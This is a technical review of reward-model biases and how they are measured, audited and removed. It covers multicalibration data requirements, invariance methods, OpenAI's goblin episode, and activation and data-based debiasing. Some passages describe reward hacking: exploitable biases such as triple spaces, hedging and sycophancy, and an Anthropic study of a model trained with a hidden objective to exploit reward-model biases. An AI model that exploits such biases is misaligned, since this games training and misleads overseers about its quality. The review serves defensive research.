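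They also removed the need for random predictions. The earlier methods with the best rates can give the same input different predictions each time, which can be harmful in a reward model. In an example adapted from Noarov and Roth, one answer always loses to its reference answer and another always wins. A random predictor gives the losing answer a score of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and gives the winning answer 2/3 two-thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. Answers that score 1/3 then win a third of the time, and answers that score 2/3 win two-thirds of the time, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But someone who used these scores to choose between the two answers, breaking ties at random, would pick the loser a third of the time.

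Permanently assigning each answer one of the two scores doesn't work, because the calibration error is then at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth's method first estimates a confidence interval for each input's label rate, which is narrow for inputs that appear often. It keeps the random predictions close to that interval before fixing them.

Requiring a weaker condition than full multicalibration saves little data. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) study predictors that are multiaccurate on every group but calibrated only overall. With randomized predictions, the number of samples needed scales as $\log|G|/\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon^{-5/2}$, or about 10,600 for the 20 features. With deterministic predictions, the saving over full multicalibration disappears once $\log|G|$ reaches about $1/\varepsilon$, which is roughly the case here.

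### Richer auditors and additional scores

Auditing takes far more data if the auditor searches for groups in a learned representation instead of a list of 20 features. Suppose it can separate groups with any flat boundary in a representation of 4,000 numbers. The VC dimension $d$ is then about 4,000, and multicalibration takes $1/\varepsilon^3+d/\varepsilon^2$ samples, or about 1.6 million.

Even this assumes that the algorithm can go through the whole class, or a fine enough sample of it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies algorithms that can search the class only by calling a learning routine, which returns the group that best fits a set of weighted examples. This is closer to how developers would search a large class. Okoroafor's algorithm uses about $d/\varepsilon^3$ samples, or 32 million here. When $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$,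 no algorithm that makes a reasonable number of calls can use far fewer samples on every class.

Adding outputs requires more data than adding groups. Some developers may want separate scores for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with correct averages at every combination of the three. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, report that for $d$ such averages the exponent rises from 3 to $d+2$. They prove the same exponent for linked properties, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a rating. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, three scores therefore take about $\varepsilon^{-5}$, or 3.2 million, samples. Each additional score multiplies the requirement by 20, whereas each additional yes-or-no feature in the group class adds only about 440 comparisons.

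### What the guarantee leaves out

These rates all use the unconditional error, so they allow an average error of up to $\varepsilon/\gamma$ within a group that makes up a fraction $\gamma$ of the data. For a group with 1% of the comparisons, the limit at $\varepsilon=0.05$ is 5, which is no restriction because the error cannot exceed 1.

The same problem affects most of the 3.5 billion conjunctions. Suppose that the 20 features are independent and each is present half the time.

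| Features that define the group | Share of the data | Error allowed within the group | Comparisons in the group, out of 17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 8,500 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.20 | 4,250 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.40 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.80 | 1,060 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.60 (no limit) | 530 |

The guarantee limits the gap between predicted and true win rates only for conjunctions of up to four features, which number about 87,000, or 0.0025% of the total. Even a limit of 0.40 would allow a model to predict a 90% win rate for a group whose true rate is 50%. The guarantee is informative for single features and some pairs, but almost uninformative for the rare combinations that a policy could learn to produce all the time.

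*Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) treats this weakness as deliberate, since a rare group has few samples. Developers who want an error of at most 0.05 inside every group with at least 1% of the data could set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0005. With a sample requirement of $\varepsilon^{-3}$, this would take 8 billion samples.

That figure is too pessimistic if the goal is only to measure the average error in each of these groups. Measuring it to within 0.05 for all the groups at once takes about 8,800 comparisons per group. If a group makes up 1% of the data, the whole dataset needs about 880,000 comparisons. Also checking 20 predicted values within each group raises that total to about 1.7 million. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) also counts samples within each group, and its requirement rises further when a group rarely receives some of the predicted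 values.

Collecting data deliberately takes even fewer labels. If developers already suspect that a reward model overrates short, confident answers with invented sources, they can write or generate such answers and collect 400 comparisons, which is no more than a common group requires. Random sampling takes many labels when developers don't know in advance which rare group matters.

Public preference datasets fall in the middle of this range. Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, released in 2022, contains about 170,000 comparisons, and Meta collected about 1.4 million for its Llama 2 models in 2023. Many research groups could obtain the 17,000 comparisons needed for multicalibration on 20 features, but reliable estimates for every 1% group would take a dataset close to the size of Meta's. No group could obtain enough data to estimate every combination of the 20 features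 separately.

Larger collections exist, such as the 40 million pairs assembled in 2025 for the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. But language models did much of the curation, so more data of this kind would not remove the curating models' biases.

### The price of a guarantee under optimisation

The bound from the previous section allows the gap between score and true reward to grow to $N\varepsilon$ under best-of-$N$. Keeping the gap below 0.05 at $N=64$ requires a calibration error below 0.0008, which takes about two billion samples at a rate of $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so this is the number of rated answers needed for a single prompt. A real reward model would have to generalise across prompts, which these rates don't cover.

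Most of these samples are needed only to cover the worst case, in which all the error falls on the highest-scoring answers. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* also gives rates for mean squared calibration error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. For this measure, the exponent is 3/2 instead of 3. Under the root-mean-square version of the best-of-$N$ bound, developers would need a root-mean-square error of about 0.0088, or a mean squared error of about 0.00008. That takes about 1.5 million samples, before multiplying by a factor for the number of groups. In the paper's upper bound, this factor is about 100 for the 3.5 billion conjunctions.

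Testing one policy takes far less data than guaranteeing the behaviour of many. If developers run best-of-64 on a random sample of prompts and collect trustworthy ratings of 400 selected answers, they can estimate the average true reward to within about 5 percentage points. This works however the reward model's errors are distributed, because the ratings come from the answers that best-of-64 selects. However, developers have to repeat the test for each new policy, and they don't learn from it how to repair the reward model. Even so, at current dataset sizes, direct tests are a much better use of data than trying to calibrate the reward model strictly enough to remain reliable under best-of-64 in the worst case.

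### When environments are the scarce resource

Methods that aim for invariance are limited instead by the number of environments. Wald and colleagues use several environments with different spurious correlations, and collecting more comparisons from the same environments doesn't make up for having too few environments.

For example, suppose preferred answers to coding prompts exceed rejected ones by 3 units of length and 1 unit of flattery on average, while for medical prompts the gaps are 1 and 3. Each feature's link with the labels changes between the two environments, so checking either one alone would show that it is unstable. But the sum of length and flattery has a gap of 4 in both. If its spread is also the same, a model can rely on this sum and appear invariant. A third environment with gaps of 1 and 1 would reveal this reliance, because the sum's gap there is 2.

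In general, let $\mu_e$ be the list of average gaps for the spurious features in environment $e$. A weighted combination $w$ looks stable if

$$w\cdot\mu_e=c\quad\text{for every environment } e .$$

With $k$ spurious features there are $k$ weights to choose, so $k$ or fewer environments usually leave some combination of the features that looks stable and still predicts the label. Usually $k+1$ environments are enough to rule out every such combination.

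*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves a result of this kind for a linear model. Invariant risk minimization is designed to find features that support the same best predictor in every environment. It is guaranteed to discard the spurious features only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. With 20 spurious features, that requires at least 21 environments. If each environment needs the 17,000 comparisons of the earlier example, the total is about 350,000.

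*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2022) gives a more hopeful result. In a variant of the same model, its algorithm repeatedly discards directions in which the features are distributed differently across environments, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, 20 spurious features would take about three to five environments. The result assumes that the environments differ in sufficiently varied ways and that the real features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. Preference data could easily violate the second assumption, since what makes a coding answer good differs from what makes medical advice good.

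An environment in preference data could be a source of prompts, the pair of models that wrote the answers, a labelling campaign or a round of iterated training. Splitting a dataset at random doesn't help, because the spurious correlations are the same in every part.

The source of the answers is probably the easiest of these to control. Developers could ask the same models to write at different lengths or in different tones and have the same people judge all the answers. That could produce many environments, but only for features that developers know how to vary.

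Edited pairs avoid the need for environments. It takes about 400 pairs to measure one feature's average effect on people's choices to within 5 percentage points, so 20 features take about 8,000. To cover interactions between features as well, developers could set all 20 at random in every rewrite, so that each rewrite provides information about every feature.

Errors in the edits accumulate. If changing one feature damages the content 2% of the time, and the failures are independent, making 20 changes damages it in $1-0.98^{20}$, or 33%, of rewrites. Under Alavi's revised theory, the limit for the bird photographs was 21% faulty edits, even with every shortcut covered.

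## What can be done about features nobody has listed

In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include "goblin" and "gremlin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

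After goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced most of them to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. These users received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as everyone else. One training reward was meant to encourage this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

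OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when that personality was not in use. Answers the model produced during training can end up in later training data, which reinforces the habit. OpenAI retired the personality, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

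The correction was simple once OpenAI knew what to correct, but nobody would have listed goblins as a spurious feature, and OpenAI found them only after training had made them common.

### Why training data can't identify spurious features

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no algorithm can separate real features from spurious ones using the training data without further assumptions or information. In their example, the label and two features are each either 0 or 1. The first feature matches the label in 75% of cases and the second in 85%, and whether one matches is independent of whether the other does.

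Two different processes could produce these data. In one, the first feature causes the label, and this link is the same everywhere. The second feature is a by-product that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. In the other process, the second feature is the stable cause, and the first is a by-product that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. Mixing the two environments in equal parts gives the same frequencies either way:

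| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only the first | 11.25% |
| Only the second | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

An algorithm that discards the second feature is right if the first process produced the data and wrong if the second did. More examples wouldn't help, because both processes produce the same frequencies. Lin and colleagues prove that for any mixed dataset in which spurious features predict the label, some other process would produce the same data and make at least one of those features a real cause.

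They also ran tests on coloured images of handwritten digits. The real feature was the digit's shape in one version and its colour in the other. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Accuracy when shape is real | Accuracy when colour is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
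| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that a partly trained model relies mainly on spurious features. Colour was the stronger predictor in both versions, so the assumption held when colour was spurious and failed when it was real. Only the method with environment labels did well on both versions.

Preference data are ambiguous in the same way. If accuracy and a confident tone both predict which answer wins, the comparisons don't show which of the two the developers want, so that information has to come from another source.

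### Using differences between labellers

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method can recover the non-spurious factors behind people's preferences without any labels for the spurious ones. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the method also uses information about which labeller gave each reward, and the proof depends on how the labellers differ.

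Ng and colleagues describe each answer by a set of hidden factors and model each labeller's reward as a weighted sum of some of these factors plus noise. If one labeller rewards accuracy, clarity and length, another accuracy, clarity and flattery, and a third accuracy, clarity and jargon, the shared factors are accuracy and clarity. They prove that a method can recover a representation with exactly the information in the shared factors, as long as the answers and the labellers' weights vary enough. With $n$ factors, for example, there must be $n$ linearly independent sets of weights.

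The shared factors are the real ones only if every labeller uses every real factor and no spurious factor influences all the labellers. Lin and colleagues show that the data can't determine which features are real, and Ng and colleagues' result is consistent with this because it relies on these added assumptions. If all three labellers also liked flattery, the method would keep it. Tie training has the same limitation when judges share a bias.

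Adding labellers makes one of these assumptions more likely to hold and the other less likely. Suppose each labeller has a 10% chance of being indifferent to bulleted lists and a 2% chance of ignoring accuracy. Among 50 independent labellers, the chance that at least one is indifferent to lists is 99.5%, so lists would almost certainly count as spurious. But there is also a 64% chance that at least one ignores accuracy, in which case accuracy would count as spurious too. A practical version would have to look for factors that most labellers use, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

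Ng and colleagues tested their method only where the spurious feature was known, so their result for unknown features remains theoretical. In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to training answers so that agreement predicted correctness, then weakened or reversed that link in the test data. Their method's worst accuracy across the tests was 63%, compared with 54% for the invariance training of Wang and colleagues and 47% for an ordinary reward model.

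### A class of functions instead of a list

Multicalibration doesn't need a list either, because developers can define the groups through a class of functions, each of which picks out a group whether or not anybody has thought of it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give as examples all conjunctions of four attributes and all small decision trees. At the extreme, the class could cover every group that a computer program of reasonable size can identify.

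An auditor for a reward model could check every word in a vocabulary of 50,000, which would include "goblin" without anyone having to suspect it. At the rough rate of $\log|G|/\varepsilon^2$ used earlier, measuring the average error for every word to within 5 percentage points takes, for each word, about 4,300 comparisons in which only one answer contains it. If "goblin" is rare enough that only one comparison in 1,000 meets that condition, the auditor needs about 4.3 million comparisons. The word is much easier to detect in the policy's answers once training has made it common, but by then the policy has already learned the habit.

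Auditing large classes also takes a lot of computing time, because it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the hard task mentioned earlier. Finding a group in which the errors $c(z)-f(z)$ don't average to zero means predicting the errors with some function in the class, so any weak agnostic learner can serve as an auditor.

The reverse also holds, so auditing can't be easier than learning. Suppose somebody wants to predict balanced yes-or-no labels with a given class of functions. They can start with a model that always predicts 50% and use an auditor to find a group for which this is wrong. Any such group has more of one label than the other, so membership helps to predict the label. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues extend this argument to full multicalibration and show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time must grow as some power of the number of groups.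 The amount of data needed grows much more slowly, so computing time can run out first.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves the same kind of equivalence for other fairness conditions, but also finds that practical learning algorithms audit effectively on real, non-worst-case data. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) studies models that divide probability among many categories, and traces some of the difficulty to sharp boundaries. It is intractable in the worst case to check every group defined by whether a weighted sum of these probabilities exceeds a threshold, but there are efficient algorithms for checks whose weight changes gradually. This suggests weighting a reward model's comparisons by how flattering they are instead of dividing them at a cutoff, though the theorem doesn't cover that case directly.

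Developers can audit for biases that nobody has named, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the class contains no biased group.

### What the auditor's representation leaves out

An auditor for text usually works with a numerical representation of the answers, which leaves some information out. *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* derives a bound on the bias that can remain as a result. For a group $g$, the bias is at most

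$$\max_I\ \frac{\alpha\tau_h+P(I)\,\big(\lambda_I\varphi_I+\psi_I\chi_I\big)}{P(g,I)},$$

where $I$ is a band of confidence values, $P(I)$ is the share of comparisons in the band, and $P(g,I)$ is the share in both the band and the group. The first term, $\alpha\tau_h$, is the error that the multicalibration tolerance allows.

The most important term is the product $\lambda_I\varphi_I$, where $\lambda_I$ is the typical size of the part of the judge's error that the representation can't predict, and $\varphi_I$ is the typical size of the part of group membership that it can't predict. The other product, $\psi_I\chi_I$, covers what the representation does contain. Here $\psi_I$ is the auditor's error in approximating the group, and $\chi_I$ is the systematic error the auditor has failed to remove.

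Because these are products, the representation needs to make only one factor small. Suppose half of the comparisons in a band belong to the group, and ignore the other terms. If the representation contains no information about the group, $\varphi_I$ is 0.5. With $\lambda_I=0.02$, the remaining bias is at most $0.02\times 0.5/0.5$, or 2 percentage points. With $\lambda_I=0.2$, the limit is 20 points. An auditor could therefore correct a bias towards goblins without knowing which answers mention them, if it could predict the judge's errors in some other way.

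The paper also proves that the term $\lambda_I\varphi_I$ is unavoidable in general. For example, suppose labellers prefer the first answer 60% of the time in one half of the comparisons and 40% in the other half. If the representation doesn't distinguish the halves, the auditor detects no error in a judge that always predicts 50%, even though that judge is off by 10 points in each half. Here $\lambda_I=0.1$ and $\varphi_I=0.5$, so the bound is exactly 10 points.

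Adding a group's label to the representation makes $\varphi_I$ and $\psi_I$ zero, so only the tolerance term remains. The paper tested this by giving CaLLM the position, length and model-family groups as extra inputs. The remaining length error fell by about 32% on average across the five datasets, with reductions of 43% to 49% on the three largest and about 10% on the other two. Position error fell by about a third on three datasets and by about 7% on the other two, while model-family error changed little.

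CaLLM removed about 60% of the judge's length error without being told about length, so its search can find some biases on its own. But even though length is one of the easiest features to measure, naming it removed another third of the error. Developers couldn't name an obscure bias for CaLLM, and they wouldn't know how much error was left.

A reward model's own representation is less useful to an auditor, because training has already used it to fit the labels. The last layer of a reward model usually computes a weighted sum of its final representation $h$, and training chooses the weights to fit the labels. If training has converged, then on the training data

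$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-f)\,(h_1-h_2)\big]=0,$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the representations of the two answers. A linear auditor that used the same representation would therefore find no errors there. To find anything new, an auditor needs fresh data, a more flexible class of functions or information that the reward model didn't use.

### Finding shortcuts by editing

Developers can also look for unknown features by changing the inputs and observing how the model responds. Alavi tested this on the photographs of cats and dogs described earlier, with eight artificial shortcuts instead of four. The experiment first measured the effect of missing some of them. Covering four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on images where only the other four misled. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and rose in none. It fell because the covered shortcuts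 had been outweighing the misleading ones, as the additive rule predicts.

A natural test for a shortcut is to randomise it and count how many predictions change, but this found no shortcuts in three of five runs. To see why, suppose that the core and the eight shortcuts each have a salience of 1. If all of them point to the right answer, the margin is 9. Reversing one shortcut lowers the margin to 7, which leaves the prediction unchanged, while reversing five lowers it to −1, which makes the prediction wrong. Shortcuts can therefore override the core together even when reversing any one of them changes nothing.

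Each shortcut does affect the score, since reversing any one of them changes the margin by 2. Alavi's procedure compares the average change in score with the change caused by edits known to be irrelevant. It found all eight shortcuts, and training on the corresponding edits raised worst-group accuracy to 71.2%, about the same as when Alavi covered all eight directly. The procedure is convenient for reward models because they already produce scores. An audit that only counts how often an edit reverses a ranking could miss redundant biases.

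The score test still needs somebody to propose the edits, a step Alavi also tried to automate. A model that describes images in words compared the classifier's mistakes and least confident answers with its most confident correct ones. A language model then turned the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background is water", and the procedure edited images to test each one.

The method identified most of the planted shortcuts, including both in UrbanCars. It did less well when scored by keyword rules that Alavi had fixed in advance, succeeding on four of five datasets under a lenient rule and two under a strict one. The test also produced false alarms, confirming 10 of 30 placebo edits, which swapped one background for another of the same type. Comparing each edit with such placebos removed these errors, but Alavi made that change after seeing the results.

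The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining. The procedure could use the benchmark's own editing tools for exact edits, but these tools exist for only three of the datasets. An image model made the generated edits.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
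| Birds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% | 86.9% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 44.8% | 42.8% | – | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, easier pairing | 55.1% | 73.2% | – | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, harder pairing | 34.1% | 46.5% | – | 44.1% |

Generated edits helped on five of the six datasets, but far less than exact edits did where both were available. The main weakness was the editing, since only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the background as intended. For celebrity hair colour, gender was the actual shortcut, but a quality check rejected the edit that changed it.

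On text, searching for spurious features added little. Alavi trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with misleading word overlap. Accuracy was 59.0% with ordinary training, 62.8% with edits chosen from the model's mistakes, and 64.7% with all 12 available types of rewrite. The search confirmed only features of style. When rewrites are easy to produce, varying every feature that shouldn't matter may work as well as finding out which of them affect the model.

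### Searching reward models for unknown biases

Early audits of reward models started from a list of features. *SEAL* (2024) used GPT-4 to label dialogues for 19 features, including the two intended values, helpfulness and harmlessness, and fitted a regression to estimate how much each feature added to the score. Such an audit can rank known biases but can't find new ones.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* uses a language model to list candidate features. The model is given several answers to a prompt with their scores and suggests attributes that seem to earn higher scores. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each attribute. The search keeps the attributes that the reward model rewards most and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers least. It then generates variations on these and repeats the process.

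The search found the Skywork reward model's preference for triple spaces between words this way, but it might never have tried spacing if one sampled answer had not contained a typo. The typo led it to try spelling errors, which lowered the score by 0.40 points on average. Repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91. The next step narrowed this to triple spaces, which raised the score by 0.41 points, although the judge preferred them only 3% of the time.

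Many biases also depend on the subject. Lists raised the score by 2.30 points when users asked for how-to guides but made no measurable difference across a broad mix of prompts. The paper therefore searched 20 topics separately and found candidate biases in seven of them. A preference for goblins in playful answers could go undetected in an average over all prompts, so a search would have to include prompts that call for playful answers.

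The judge's opinion determines what counts as a bias. One of the ten confirmed "biases" was suggesting a mental-health professional, if the topic caused distress, to users who wanted support for a conspiracy theory. Many people would consider that good advice. If the judge shares a reward model's bias, the search discards that bias. This is a serious risk for flattery, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did. The search also avoids attributes that would take major rewriting to change, so it misses some important ones, such as a misleading overall argument.

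*RewardExplainer* (2026) also uses the biases it discovers for training. It generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, tested them with edited answers and combined those that passed into six mechanisms that a policy might exploit. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from such mechanisms improved their results on two benchmarks of reward hacking and judge bias, while largely preserving general performance. These tests use fixed answers, so they don't show what a policy would exploit after the correction.

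### A policy that looks for biases itself

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, suggests another reason not to rely on a list. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, although its training had never rewarded it for doing so. It had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

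If a policy has this tendency, removing the biases it exploited in training may not be enough, because it can also exploit others described in its training documents. The experiment doesn't show that a policy would discover unknown biases, since the documents described all 52. It also doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the tendency, because the researchers created it deliberately. The goblins, by contrast, could have spread just as a habit of style.

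The researchers also asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model without telling them how it was trained. Three teams discovered its hidden objective, using techniques that included searching the training data and analyzing the model's internal representations. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find the objective.

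## What happened when several biases were removed from reward models together

Researchers have tried to remove several known biases at once from real reward models. Their methods include editing the model's internal activations, adding rewritten answers to its training data, and changing how much each training comparison counts. Few researchers checked whether other features changed as a result.

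### Removing four biases from a model's activations

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty, an answer's position in a list, agreement with the user, and the writing styles of particular language models. They found all five biases in every model, though the direction of the length bias varied. The table shows how often each model ranked a correct answer to a school math problem above an incorrect one, before and after a correction for length.

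| Reward model | Short correct answer, before | Verbose correct answer, before | Short, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |

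The old DeBERTa model favoured verbose answers so strongly that it looked accurate on them, but it did no better than chance on short ones. The four newer models penalised verbosity. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, which Fein and colleagues suggest created the opposite bias.

All five models also penalised hedging. They ranked correct answers above unhedged incorrect ones 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

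To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues average the model's final internal representation over answers that have the feature and over answers that lack it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$. For several biases, they adjust the directions so that they are perpendicular to one another, then subtract the part of the representation $h$ that lies along each:

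$$h_{\text{null}}=h-\alpha\sum_k (p_k^{\top}h)\,p_k .$$

At full strength ($\alpha=1$), nothing along these directions is left for the score to use. If the reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum $w^{\top}h$, the corrected score is

$$w^{\top}h-\sum_k (w^{\top}p_k)(p_k^{\top}h).$$

The method therefore also works by subtraction, like the linear corrections that Lamparth and colleagues analysed, but it finds each feature in the model's representation instead of measuring it in the text.

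The corrections mostly worked when applied one at a time. The average penalty for hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero. But on questions the four newer models could answer, the rate at which they preferred the direct version of a correct answer fell from 85–100% to 56–77%. A policy could exploit this by hedging answers it has good reason to be sure of.

The position correction was less consistent across models. On multiple-choice mathematics, it cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across answer positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but made no difference for Skywork Llama 8B.

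The right strength also varied between models. In another test, the reward models chose between stating low, medium and high confidence in a correct answer. Removing the confidence directions at full strength removed a bias from Skywork Qwen 8B, raising the correlation between the chosen level and the model's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork Llama 8B, it removed useful information and cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half strength left the correlation almost unchanged.

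Fein and colleagues then removed the directions for length, position, uncertainty and confidence together. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, the same as with the length correction alone. The largest loss in any model was 1.9 points. Their statistical test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is roughly the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard.

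This shows that a joint correction can preserve accuracy, but we don't know whether it removed all four biases, because Fein and colleagues measured the biases only after correcting each one separately. Making the directions perpendicular keeps them from interfering with each other in the formula, but a feature such as hedging may also affect the score through directions that the method didn't find.

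The joint correction also narrowed the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. When it left out the confidence directions, it reduced the gap from 10.7 points to 5.5 for Skywork Qwen 8B and from 20.2 to 5.0 for another Skywork model. Unless developers rescaled the scores, a policy trained on them could look less biased partly because it was optimised less.

Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy, and the best-of-64 test described earlier used only their length correction.

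### Why sycophancy resisted removal

Agreement with the user was harder to correct because it is sometimes useful. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question. On questions a reward model otherwise got right, an incorrect suggestion led it to prefer the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. On questions it otherwise got wrong, a correct suggestion often helped.

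Removing the direction for agreement from Skywork Qwen 8B reduced its harmful agreement on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, from 36.5% to 16.0%, but also reduced its helpful agreement from 57.0% to 16.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 on multiple-choice mathematics, the same change reduced helpful agreement from 96.3% to 27.6% and increased harmful agreement from 75.6% to 88.7%.

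To find out why, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish harmful from helpful agreement using the reward model's representation. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 at distinguishing long answers from short ones. A method that removes a single direction can't remove harmful agreement and keep the helpful kind if the representation barely separates them. Other methods may have the same problem, since agreement helps exactly where the reward model can't identify the correct answer.

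Fein and colleagues call biases such as length "low-complexity" and biases such as sycophancy and writing style "high-complexity". All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. But the evidence that style is hard to remove is weaker. The classifier's score for detecting style fell from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62 after the researchers removed one direction, much as it did for the biases they call low-complexity.

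Correcting a reward model for ten simple features may do less damage than correcting it for sycophancy alone, so the number of features is a poor measure of how difficult joint debiasing is.

### Training on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, used a language model to rewrite the losing answer to add the feature, and kept the original winner. They then fine-tuned four existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 such comparisons per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary examples.

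Training reward models separately on each of five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) reduced their average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% of test pairs to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on three features together, and the table compares the changes in disagreement, in percentage points.

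| Feature | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −15.1 |
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −17.9 |
| Structure | +4.7 | not included |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | not included |

Joint training kept most of the gains from the separate runs but lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. The gains for jargon and vagueness were slightly smaller, but the joint run used only 500 rewritten answers per feature, compared with 750 for jargon and 1,000 for vagueness in the separate runs, so the smaller gains don't necessarily mean that the corrections interfered with each other. In the separate runs, only the changes for jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than statistical noise.

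The joint run left out structure and sycophancy, the two features whose biases had got worse. Before the correction, the models chose structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic answers somewhat less often. The extra training lowered both preferences further because the method always puts the added feature in the losing answer, which teaches the model to treat it as a sign of low quality. The ties that Moya and colleagues propose avoid this problem because training on a tie stops changing the two answers' scores once they are equal.

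Bharadwaj and colleagues report the joint run's effects only on length, jargon and vagueness, so their results don't show whether correcting these three biases also changed the models' preference for lists or flattery. They also didn't train a policy.

### When style points to the wrong answer

RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, tests whether style can lead them to prefer incorrect answers. Each answer comes in a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the incorrect answer does in Hard comparisons, and the styles match in Normal comparisons.

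A model that ignored style would score about the same on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. Some loss on Easy comparisons is therefore expected after debiasing, since style had been raising the model's scores there. A loss on Normal comparisons is more worrying, and a model that does worse on Easy than on Hard comparisons has probably acquired the opposite bias.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, corrected for Markdown with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They made 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one with Markdown and one without. They then chose the ten features that responded to Markdown most strongly and consistently, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

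Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal ones. Much of the bias remained. A Skywork model still scored 83.9% on Easy comparisons and 56.5% on Hard ones. In a separate test with that model, adding polite phrases to incorrect answers lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and a correction for politeness raised it to 66.0%. Sun and colleagues didn't combine this correction with the earlier one.

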